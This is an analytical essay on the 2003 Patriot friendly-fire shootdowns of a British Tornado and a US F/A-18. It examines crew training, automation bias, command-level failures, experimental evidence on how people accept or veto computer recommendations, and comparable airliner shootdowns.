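Two shootdowns in eleven engagements also leave a wide range of possible underlying rates. The usual exact method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 52 percent, assuming that the engagements were independent and the risk stayed constant. Neither assumption really holds, because commanders changed how they ran the batteries after the Tornado's loss. Still, the sample shows that a false label could get past every safeguard, and this happened twice within eleven days, in two different batteries. The sample is too small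 to show whether training, software or the command network mattered most. It also cannot show whether any later reform worked, because Patriot did not launch again in that war after the F/A-18.

### Hawley's argument

Hawley's explanation starts with how automation changed the operator's job. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe how operators of early air-defence systems worked the controls against one threat at a time. In later systems the computer took over much of the perceiving and deciding, and the operator became a supervisor. Supervisors still need what psychologists call situation awareness, which means noticing what is around them, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Operators who do the work by hand build this awareness as they go, but supervisors have to maintain it while doing very little. Hawley interpreted Vane's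 minute of panic as a crew scrambling to regain it.

He then argues that supervising takes more expertise than operating, although people who buy automated systems often expect the opposite. The software handles the ordinary cases and leaves the crew with the unusual ones. To overrule it sensibly, the crew has to understand how it reaches its answers and when it goes wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a Catch-22 in which designers bring in the computer because they think it does the job better than people, then rely on people to notice when it is wrong. Automation also makes the expertise harder to acquire, because a trainee whose console does the work has less chance to progress from easy cases to hard ones.

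According to Hawley, the Army responded to its success in the 1991 Gulf War by using less experienced Patriot crews and giving them less training, most of it drills. Hawley and colleagues observed that the air defence branch taught the air battle much as it taught equipment setup, as a sequence of tasks with a standard for each. A trainee could meet every standard and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle as a whole. The Army's board of inquiry similarly called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

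Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and Hawley found that the information never reached the crews' training or procedures. Crews therefore kept trusting the system not to confuse an aircraft with a missile. The air defence branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. By the time the war began, he argues, the Army had made its crews prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. He places little blame on the crews because they did what the Army had taught them to do.

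The claims about training are the best supported, because the laboratory staff observed the training themselves and the Army's board agreed with them. The claim about uncritical trust is harder to establish because nobody measured how much the crews trusted the software. Hawley has to infer it from what the crews did and the culture around them.

The Tornado case fits the theory less well than he implies. The crew did look for other evidence by sending an IFF query, and may not have known that this was not an independent check. A more sceptical crew might also have fired if its console showed a missile coming straight at it with only seconds to act. The crew's behaviour is consistent with blind trust, but also with a reasonable response to bad information. Distinguishing the two would take experiments that vary operators' trust and the quality of their information separately.

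### How long it takes to qualify

Hawley and colleagues compared the training time of American Patriot operators with that of two other groups doing similar work. The American figures come from conversations with people who knew the system.

| Operator | Route to qualification | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About four months of Patriot courses, then as little as four months in a unit | About 8 months |
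| US Patriot enlisted operator | 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months in a unit | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | Courses alternating with service, first as an enlisted operator and then as a junior officer | 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | Four months at an academy, then two to three years of supervised work | 28 months |

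They concluded that both comparison groups kept people in preparation more than three times as long as the US Army did. This holds for officers, but the Israeli total covers a whole career path, including time spent on other duties around the battery. The gap nearly disappears for enlisted operators. The shortest Israeli stages add up to about ten months before a soldier fully qualifies as a tactical control assistant, compared with nine in the American system. However, the Israelis spent all of their course time on the air battle, while the Americans spent more than half of theirs learning to maintain equipment.

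Israeli and American training differed most in how they prepared officers, who check identities and approve targets. An Israeli officer had served as an operator before he trained for that job, while an American could reach it eight months after his first Patriot lesson. Israel also chose the tactical directors at its battalion command posts from experienced battery crews and gave them six more weeks of training. Israeli crew members had to pass regular practical exams, and anyone who failed was automatically taken off alert duty.

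The comparison does not show that longer training prevents friendly fire, because Hawley and colleagues gave no error rates alongside the training times. They also said that neither organisation necessarily had the right answer. They cited an estimate by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Other researchers they cited put the figure at 10,000 hours. These are general estimates that were not derived from air defence.

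Their advice is that trainees should qualify by showing they can do the job, not by completing a fixed number of weeks, and that the test should cover the whole air battle. Trainees should practise under an expert who explains their mistakes straight away, since running through scenarios unsupervised teaches much less. Crews should train as teams, and their scenarios should include events they haven't been briefed on.

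The researchers also warned against simply adding the 2003 incidents to the syllabus. Trainees who see the same kind of false missile often enough will learn to spot it by rote, but the next anomaly may look different. Training has to teach operators when to trust the software and when not to. The researchers doubted that even well-prepared operators could make that distinction reliably, and called for more research.

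### Which recommendations the Army adopted

The laboratory's two main recommendations to Vane in 2004 were that the Army rethink its use of automation so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and that it raise the expertise of its crews. The Army made more progress on the equipment and the chain of command than on the crews.

New software, Post-Deployment Build 6, addressed many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. With it, the Army tested a fire coordination centre at the battalion command post, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser. The centre was meant to move firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team with a better view of the airspace. The Army still had to find out whether the larger team could decide quickly enough.

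In the months before the 2006 test, the unit's soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required performance. During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were "still all-too-frequent". The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems, according to Hawley, whose team came under strong pressure to support the release and leave the fixes for later.

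Hawley gives a bureaucratic reason why training lagged behind. If a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan for fixing it before the Army would release the system, and an independent evaluator tracked the plan's progress. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand the same for a training fault. It could inform the commands that ran the schools and the units, but they did not have to reply. Testers often labelled operator problems as training issues that somebody could fix later, and Hawley found that nobody dealt with most of them.

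Ten years later, Hawley reported some real changes. The Army had accepted that the system is not always right, which he considered perhaps the most important change. It had also added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions. Trainees now practised on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught them to query the system about a track's type and identity before believing it.

The Army had not substantially lengthened training, either in schools or in units. It had mostly added material to the old courses rather than adopting the new approaches that researchers recommended. Its normal personnel system still rotated soldiers into other jobs before they had spent enough time at the consoles to become truly proficient.

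After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force made a more drastic change that did not depend on the crews' skill. It barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, according to Hawley. In effect, consent moved from the battery and battalion to an officer further away who might see more of the airspace. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone could obtain permission, and wrote that it took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire by the time the Air Force imposed the restriction.

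Little public evidence exists on crew training since then. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that researchers developed and validated to improve the decision-making of less experienced Patriot crew members. The trainer addresses part of Hawley's complaint, but its validation does not show how many units use it or for how long.

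Trevithick (2025), in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, quotes the Army's vice chief of staff, General James Mingus, calling Patriot "our most stressed force element". Only 14 battalions were available, and one had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. The Army planned to add four more. Long deployments may give crews more hours at the console, but they leave less time for supervised practice on hard cases. A growing force will also need many new operators. The expansion includes a command network that links Patriot to other sensors, which could give an isolated crew the wider view that the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked, without requiring more expertise.

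### Causes above the crew

McCarthy's 2013 MIT thesis analyses the Tornado's loss as a failure of control across the whole military organisation. He used CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), a method devised by his supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats an organisation as a hierarchy in which each level restricts what the level below may do and relies on reports from it. At each level, the analyst asks which safety rule was missing or failed, what the people there knew, and why their actions made sense to them. In this view, accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the parts interact unsafely.

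McCarthy found failures at every level above the battery. The Patriot battalion allowed the battery to operate with Mode 4 IFF as its only means of identifying friendly aircraft. The battalion could have radioed the crew to narrow the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles by typing in new values, but McCarthy found no sign that the battalion did so. Commanders had consciously decided to put the battery on duty before its communications equipment arrived, because the troops at Camp Doha needed protection from missiles.

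The RAF air wing checked only Mode 4 before take-off, and nobody reported the lack of IFF replies once the Tornado was in the air. The land command in Kuwait ran the Army's air defences, and the air command in Saudi Arabia ran the flights. The two commands exchanged liaison officers, but the battery still had no complete picture of friendly aircraft. McCarthy holds the air command responsible for the approach procedures that the Board had criticised. He thinks the combined headquarters in Qatar, which oversaw both commands, should have set policies on IFF checks, on keeping aircraft and batteries apart, and on adjusting the software's criteria to the enemy they faced.

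The thesis relies mainly on the published British summary and the Defense Science Board's short report. McCarthy could identify which safeguards were missing, but he often had to guess why. He says it is unclear whether the battalion ever considered the risk of misidentifying a friendly aircraft, and he cannot explain why the liaison officers did not solve the coordination problem. His findings about the higher headquarters are therefore less certain than those about the battery and the aircraft, for which the British investigators had physical evidence and interviews.

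McCarthy and Hawley largely agree about the crew. Neither treats the soldiers as the main cause, and both criticise the Army for teaching them to trust the software's labels. Both also think a system can gradually become dangerous through steps that each look reasonable. Hawley traces this process over about 25 years, as the Army added automation to Patriot without rethinking the operator's role. McCarthy concentrates on wartime changes, chiefly the failed transponder and the missing data link.

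McCarthy and Hawley differ on who was responsible for the training. McCarthy's hierarchy contains only the commands that fought the war, so he assigns the crew's poor preparation to the battalion headquarters. Hawley traces it to the contractors, testers, schools and personnel offices that shaped Patriot crews long before they reached Kuwait. Hawley is more convincing on training, since a battalion could hardly make up for years of short courses and inexperienced postings during a deployment. McCarthy is better on aircraft routes and IFF procedures, which play almost no part in Hawley's diagram.

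The difference affects how much training can be expected to help. Only one of McCarthy's nine final recommendations concerns Patriot crews' skills, while four deal with IFF on the aircraft. Tighter classification criteria, a safer approach route or a transponder warning in the cockpit could each have saved the Tornado, even if the Patriot crew had known no more than they did. These measures also take effect before the emergency begins, so they use none of the seconds an operator has to decide.

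His one recommendation for crews is to learn to judge a track's type independently of the computer and override the computer when it is wrong. He does not estimate how long that would take.

### What a better-trained crew could have caught

The two published figures for how long the Patriot crew had to decide in the Tornado shootdown differ widely. The RAF's Board of Inquiry put it at about a minute. Hawley, who worked with the classified board papers, puts it at less than ten seconds. He mentions this in passing as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although the software had not labelled the Tornado as one. The figures may measure different periods, such as the whole time after the label appeared and the time left after the IFF query failed. Neither source specifies when the period began.

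If the crew had less than ten seconds, expertise could have helped only through quick recognition. An operator who had seen many false missiles might have sensed that something was wrong and held fire. He could not have consulted the battalion, and McCarthy thinks the radio relay through the neighbouring battery would have been too slow in any case.

A well-trained crew with a full minute had a reasonable chance of recognising the error. In McCarthy's approximate timeline, the radar detected the Tornado before it began its descent, and the software classified it as a missile only during the descent. The console's flight history might therefore have shown an object flying like an aircraft on its way to an air base. A crew who also knew how broad the software's criteria were, and which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had, would have had good reason to doubt the classification.

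Under the crew's orders, recognising the target as any kind of aircraft would have been reason enough to hold fire. They did not need to know that it was British, which training could not have told them.

Waiting would also have helped, since the Board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But a crew trained to wait would sometimes do so when the missile was real, and could lose the radar and perhaps their own lives. Switching off the radar would have denied a real anti-radiation missile the signal it was homing on, although some such missiles can continue towards a radar that has gone silent. It would also have left Camp Doha without that battery's cover. The Army's drills did not train crews in the judgment needed to choose between these options in seconds.

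Hawley has given two accounts of what was on the screen when the F/A-18 was shot down. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the software had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, which agrees with Central Command's account. In 2017 Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no missile. In the second account, the PAC-3 interceptor switched on its own radar near the expected target, found no missile, and homed in on White's jet, which happened to be nearby.

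If the track was the aircraft, its speed should have shown that it wasn't a missile, and anyone who opened the data tab that Riggs described could have caught the mistake. If it was a phantom, its recorded speed might have matched a missile's, and the tab might not have shown anything suspicious. To catch the mistake, the crew would have needed to know that interference could create such tracks, or at least that other batteries were seeing them. The Army had not shared that knowledge among its units, so the crews could not have learned it in training.

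Hawley agrees with Riggs that an order from the battalion command post to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch. He adds that commanders had put launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss because they wanted a second look before any engagement, and that the tactical director who gave the order meant only to have them ready. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure.

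If Hawley is right, the officer never meant to consent to a launch, which earlier public accounts left unsettled. No information about the track would have warned him. He needed to know what state the batteries were in and what his order would make them do. Training can teach this, but the standby practice was at most eleven days old, so he must have had little chance to rehearse it. A display that showed the batteries' mode, or software that asked for confirmation when a launcher returned to ready, would have protected him better than more months in a classroom.

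There was still a chance to stop the missiles in flight. The Army's board of inquiry decided that enough evidence was available after the launch to end the engagement, and it recommended that a general reprimand the director for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair and called it hindsight bias. He does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand, and Central Command announced no disciplinary action. To stop the missiles, the director would have had to realise that his order had launched them, reject a track that several batteries seemed to confirm, and get a "hold fire" command through. Better training would have improved his odds at each step, but he had only the missiles' flight time to complete all three.

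The closest thing to a trial of the training remedy came after the war, when the Army began using examples like these to teach crews to question the software. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not explicitly trained for. He gives no numbers, so the errors may have become rarer, but the training had not eliminated them.

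## What experiments show about short decision times and vetoes

The record of the Tornado's loss does not settle whether the Patriot crew trusted the computer blindly or responded sensibly to bad information. Experimenters can get closer to an answer because they know which advice is wrong and can vary how long people have to judge it. The experiments below test separate parts of the operator's job: watching for hours, judging what the computer shows, and checking it before time runs out. People do badly at each part for a different reason, so a change that helps with one may not help with another. None of the experiments reproduces a Patriot battery under attack.

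### Noticing late after a long watch

The study of long watches began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed targets. To test how attention holds up over time, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one (*The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, 1948). They missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. The jumps were easy to see, so poor eyesight or lack of skill did not explain the misses.

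Bertuccelli compared Patriot operators with the staff of a nuclear plant, who also wait a long time for an event that requires a quick, precise response. A Patriot console gives more help than Mackworth's clock did, because the software displays a symbol for the target and puts the target in a queue. An operator whose attention has drifted does not have to find the track himself, but he does have to notice if the symbol is wrong, and the console has no alert for that.

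Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong guidance from automation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. A missed veto in automatic mode is closer to omission, since the software gives no sign of a problem and the operator does nothing. Most experiments on military recommendations measure commission, so they are better evidence about wrongful consent than about missed vetoes. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) is a rare direct comparison of consent and veto. Its participants supervised simulated drones under manual control, consent and veto, and did best under consent.

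Research on automated cars has produced the most measurements of how long people take to resume a task they had left to a machine. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of a little under three seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. These times run only until the driver takes control, which he may do before he understands the situation. A Patriot operator also has a harder job. The car alerts the driver to take over, but a Patriot computer that has mistaken an aircraft for a missile does not prompt the operator to step in. The driver can see the road and has practised steering for years, while the operator cannot see the aircraft and depends largely on the same radar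 and software that made the mistake. If the operator holds fire because he is unsure, he may let a real missile through, whereas an unsure driver can usually brake safely.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

One test of over-acceptance came out of the US Navy's work on a Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment with 64 undergraduates, each trained for about an hour and a half. The students used a printed table of missiles and targets to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. They did this twice, once with the plain table and once with symbols ranking the computer's top three missiles. For half of them, the briefing included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

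The students decided significantly faster with the recommendation, but they were no more accurate. Those who received a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those who received a right one (p = 0.024). They took no longer to decide, which suggests that the conflicting intelligence seldom made them stop and work through the problem. The p-value should be treated with some caution because the statistical test is meant for paired answers from the same people, but right and wrong recommendations apparently went to different students. Cummings and Guerlain did not claim to have established cause and effect.

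They still changed the design because of the result. The computer would find the missiles that could reach the target, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. They also cited an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots did better with correct computer advice than with none, but worse with wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show people what is happening and let them decide what to do. Patriot's console in 2003 was closer to the opposite, with the missile symbol on the main display and the speed that might have contradicted it behind a tab.

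Making the computer more accurate can make its remaining errors harder to catch. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman gave 18 people a simulated targeting task with computer support at two levels of reliability. At the higher level, the computer's errors did more damage when it recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. At the lower level, the type of support made no difference. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A Patriot operator may see thousands of correct classifications before a wrong one.

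The largest experiment used a task that sounds much like a Patriot crew's. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wingtip and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was right, and gave none in control trials.

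Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the trials with a recommendation. Describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised the rate by only about two percentage points. Knowledge of AI had a larger but uneven effect. The estimated chance of switching to match the AI was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little.

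These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they look, because most participants could not do the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when random guessing would average 2.5. People who are close to guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer, so switching to the computer's may be reasonable. The figures also include switches that corrected a mistake.

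In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets recruited at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians. In the easier trials, where a careful look could reveal the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 cases (3.9 percent) and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9 percent).

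The totals of 516 and 1,592 appear to include trials in which the AI was right, so rates based on them understate how often bad advice worked. In a statistical model that used only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for practice scores, age and other differences, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. Even these rates understate the effect on participants who first answered correctly, because they include trials in which the first answer was already wrong and so matched the bad advice.

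The cadets also responded more sensibly to information about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when it had been extensively tested as when it had not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it, because the cadets had volunteered and knew more about AI, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier.

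The cadets were no better at avoiding the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did this in about 45 percent of trials. The AI was right in roughly half of the trials, so that figure would mean people rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. More likely, the study counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it, so someone who was right from the start and kept his answer was counted as rejecting the AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often an operator would wrongly dismiss a real missile.

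Recommendations can sway people even when they contain no information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether the people in a simulation were enemy combatants or civilians. An artificial agent then disagreed at random with some of their decisions, and participants reversed most of those decisions. They trusted a robot in the room no more than one on a screen, and the most human-looking version only modestly more than the least human-looking one.

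### Too little time to cross-check

An operator who is sceptical of the computer may still have no time to act on his doubts. The best evidence comes from airline pilots. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The aircraft's automation proposed how to carry out an instruction and waited for the pilot's approval, much as Patriot does in semi-automatic mode. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation was going to carry out a sound instruction incorrectly.

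The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst with conflicts over how the automation would carry out an instruction, and were most likely to miss one when the system did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. The pilots were qualified, knew the equipment and had the authority to refuse. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the battalion officer was in a similar position, because he asked for launchers to be ready and the system did more than he expected.

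Several later experiments support the view that people rely more on a tool when they have less time. *Offloading Score* (2026), which measures how much programmers rely on AI, calls the evidence robust and cites seven studies from 1993 to 2025. But its own tasks lasted one or four hours, so it is weak evidence about decisions that take seconds. In the aircraft survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder trials. Those trials both hid more of the aircraft and made greater demands on participants' time, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

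*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medicine, cites evidence that people rely more on AI advice when they have little time to look at a case before receiving it, and that people with enough time afterwards evaluate the advice better and are less likely to follow it blindly. Participants in the aircraft survey had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. A Patriot operator who first looks at a track because a missile symbol has appeared on it has no earlier judgment of his own to compare with the computer's classification. In this respect, the survey probably overstates how independent a crew would be.

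Extra time does not guarantee a better decision. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants with more at stake took longer to decide, yet tended to defer more often to an AI that was wrong. The increase in deference was a trend, not a firm result, but it is a reason not to assume that operators would use a longer veto window to check the system's judgment. Some may spend the extra seconds worrying or looking at the same symbol again.

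*From 911 to Hospital* cites a study in which people under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions but communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. If the same holds for a Patriot crew, stress would interfere less with pressing a button they have pressed in hundreds of drills than with talking clearly to the battalion about an odd track.

### A worked example of the time available

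The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe real Patriot settings. Suppose an object first appears on the console when it is 40 km away, and the operator can no longer stop the engagement once the object is within 10 km. The operator has 50 seconds to veto the engagement if the object travels at 600 metres per second, and 20 seconds if it travels at 1,500 metres per second, roughly the speed of a short-range ballistic missile.

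The operator can't spend all of that time on checks. The software has to classify the track, he has to notice it, and he has to leave enough time to press "hold fire". The table first subtracts the time for these steps, then the time for each check in turn, starting with the data already on the console and ending with the call to the battalion.

| Step | Assumed time | Left at 600 m/s | Left at 1,500 m/s |
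|---|---|---|---|
| Window opens | | 50 s | 20 s |
| Software classifies the track | 5 s | 45 s | 15 s |
| Operator notices it | 3 s | 42 s | 12 s |
| Time kept for pressing "hold fire" | 2 s | 40 s | 10 s |
| Reads speed, height and flight history | 8 s | 32 s | 2 s |
| Sends an IFF query and reads the result | 4 s | 28 s | Does not fit |
| Calls the battalion and gets an answer | 20 s | 8 s | Does not fit |

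At the lower speed, the operator has time for every check and eight seconds left to weigh the results. At the higher speed, he can read the track data and have two seconds left to decide, or send an IFF query and have six seconds left, but he does not have time for both. Calling the battalion would take the entire window.

All the steps together take 42 seconds, so the operator can finish them only if the object is flying at about 710 metres per second or less. To allow the same checks at 1,500 metres per second, the console would have to show the object at 73 km instead of 40 km. For the faster target, longer warning therefore helps more than any plausible increase in the operator's speed, since reading faster would save at most a few seconds.

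Small delays change the result. If the operator has been on watch for hours and takes 10 seconds to notice the track instead of 3, he has one second left in the slower case and no time to read the data in the faster one. If the battalion takes 30 seconds to answer instead of 20, there is no time for the call in either case. A second track arriving at the same time doubles what he has to read. The Board of Inquiry's estimate of about a minute for the Tornado crew is close to the slower case. Hawley's figure of less than ten seconds is too short even to notice the track, read its data and press the button, which takes 13 seconds here.

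When the computer mislabels an aircraft as a missile, the operator may have more time than the label suggests. A jet flying at a typical 250 metres per second needs two minutes to cover the 30 km. An operator who starts by checking the speed learns that the label is probably wrong and that he has time to make the other checks. This helps less if the computer changes the label late, when the aircraft is already close, as it apparently did with the Tornado.

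A check also has to produce strong enough evidence to change the decision. Bertuccelli suggested analysing Patriot crews with signal detection theory, in which an operator sets a threshold for action based on the odds and the harm from each kind of mistake. With his rough figures of 1,000 deaths from a missed warhead and 10 from a mistaken launch, an operator who wants to minimise expected deaths should fire whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 10 / (10 + 1,000), or about 1 percent. If he starts from even odds, he should hold fire only if the evidence is at least 100 times more likely to come from an aircraft than from a missile.

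An encrypted IFF reply or a steady speed of 250 metres per second would meet that standard, but a vague feeling that the track looks odd would not. An operator who accepts a missile symbol after a weak check may therefore be reasoning correctly from the losses he has in mind, without automation bias. The calculation changes when the target is an anti-radiation missile, which threatens the battery instead of a city. If the missile would kill the three people in the control station and the aircraft carries two, the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 3), or 40 percent, and a much weaker check could justify waiting.

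### How far the laboratory resembles a battery

Many of these experiments used students or members of the public with minutes or hours of preparation, whereas a qualified Patriot crew has months. The West Point results suggest that people with relevant training resist bad advice better, though the cadets were not air-defence operators. The Boeing 757 pilots showed that experience has limits too. In Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, professional controllers found conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Controllers who had worked with imperfect automation were more confident that they could manage without it, so they had noticed that it was unreliable.

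No participant was under attack. A student who wrongly rejects a recommendation loses a point, while a Patriot operator who wrongly rejects a missile warning may die with his crew. Fear could make an operator examine the evidence more carefully or fire sooner, and the Army had trained its 2003 crews to fire early. Even the experiments that come closest to this pressure, such as *Raising the Stakes*, have stakes far below those of a war. None of the experiments can show how a frightened crew of three talk to each other, which matters when one person checks identities and another presses the button.

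The most serious difference between these experiments and Patriot operations is how often the computer is wrong. In the aircraft survey it gave bad advice about half the time, and in Olson and Sarter's descents something went wrong on every flight. Participants in such experiments soon learn to expect errors, and research on reliable automation suggests that they catch more of them as a result. A Patriot operator who has never seen the system report a false missile has not learned to expect one, so he would probably miss errors more often than the participants did.

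Experimenters make errors common because rare ones would take too long to study. If a computer wrongly labeled one friendly track in 4,000, the rate used earlier to illustrate the odds in Iraq, an experimenter would have to show crews 80,000 tracks to see how they handle 20 errors. At one track a minute, that would take more than 1,300 hours.

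## What other air-defence shootdowns show about operators under time pressure

Unlike the people in the experiments, crews in real shootdowns believed that a missile or an enemy aircraft was about to attack them. Four shootdowns from other years can be compared on the same points: what the system indicated, what people decided, how long they had, and whether they could have corrected the error. US Navy cruisers destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024. An Iranian battery destroyed a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and Kuwaiti forces brought down three American F-15Es in March 2026. A person chose to fire in the first three cases and, according to press reports, in the fourth.

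### Iran Air 655: the computer had the right data

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship carried Aegis, which combines radar, computers and missile control. The captain, Will Rogers, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and approved the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

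Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain it was an F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One operator had also read a military IFF code, which the investigators thought came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He had apparently left his equipment querying the airport after the airliner flew on.

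Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, more than three times the one minute that the British Board of Inquiry said the Patriot crew had in the Tornado case. His crew could have corrected the error from their own consoles, and one officer did warn him that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless, though unlike Rogers he was not in a gunfight.

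The investigators blamed stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data". The crew expected an attack and treated each ambiguous report as further evidence of one. They also radioed warnings and took the lack of reply as a bad sign, but most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

The Vincennes's equipment made the mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The Patriot console similarly kept the target's speed behind a tab. Both systems had the correct data, but someone under pressure had to look for it.

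### Ukraine International 752: a wrong direction and no contact with command

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were expecting a counter-attack because Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier. One of their air-defence units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Binnie (2020) identifies the weapon as a Tor-M1, a Russian-made system that carries its radar and missiles on one tracked vehicle.

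According to Iran's final report, the crew had moved the vehicle about 100 metres and failed to realign it, so every direction on its display was wrong by 105 degrees (Iran International, *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*). An earlier Iranian report put the error at 107 degrees and, according to DW, said that it "initiated a hazard chain". An airliner climbing from Tehran's airport, south-east of the unit, would probably have seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

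The operator then tried to reach his command centre and failed. Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet* reports that the crew fired twice without the approval they needed from senior officers. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was similarly isolated, but its crew had authority to fire in self-defence, whereas on Iran's own account the Tor operator had no authority to fire at all without permission.

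Amir Ali Hajizadeh, a commander in the Revolutionary Guards, said days after the shootdown that the operator had had ten seconds to decide. His force had fired the missiles, so he had a reason to stress how little time there was. The figure also fits poorly with Iran's reading of the flight recorders. The second missile reached the aircraft about 25 seconds after the first by that reading, so the whole engagement lasted longer than ten seconds. A crew that held fire would have seen the airliner continue to climb.

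The alignment error alone does not explain the decision. Rotating a display by 105 degrees changes a target's direction but not its distance, speed or height. An operator could therefore have compared the track's speed and climb with those of a cruise missile, if he had the time and training. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by the Canadian government's forensic team, concludes that Iran provided nothing to establish which steps he took, or failed to take, to tell an airliner from a threat. Iran also treated the quality of his training and supervision as outside the scope of its final report.

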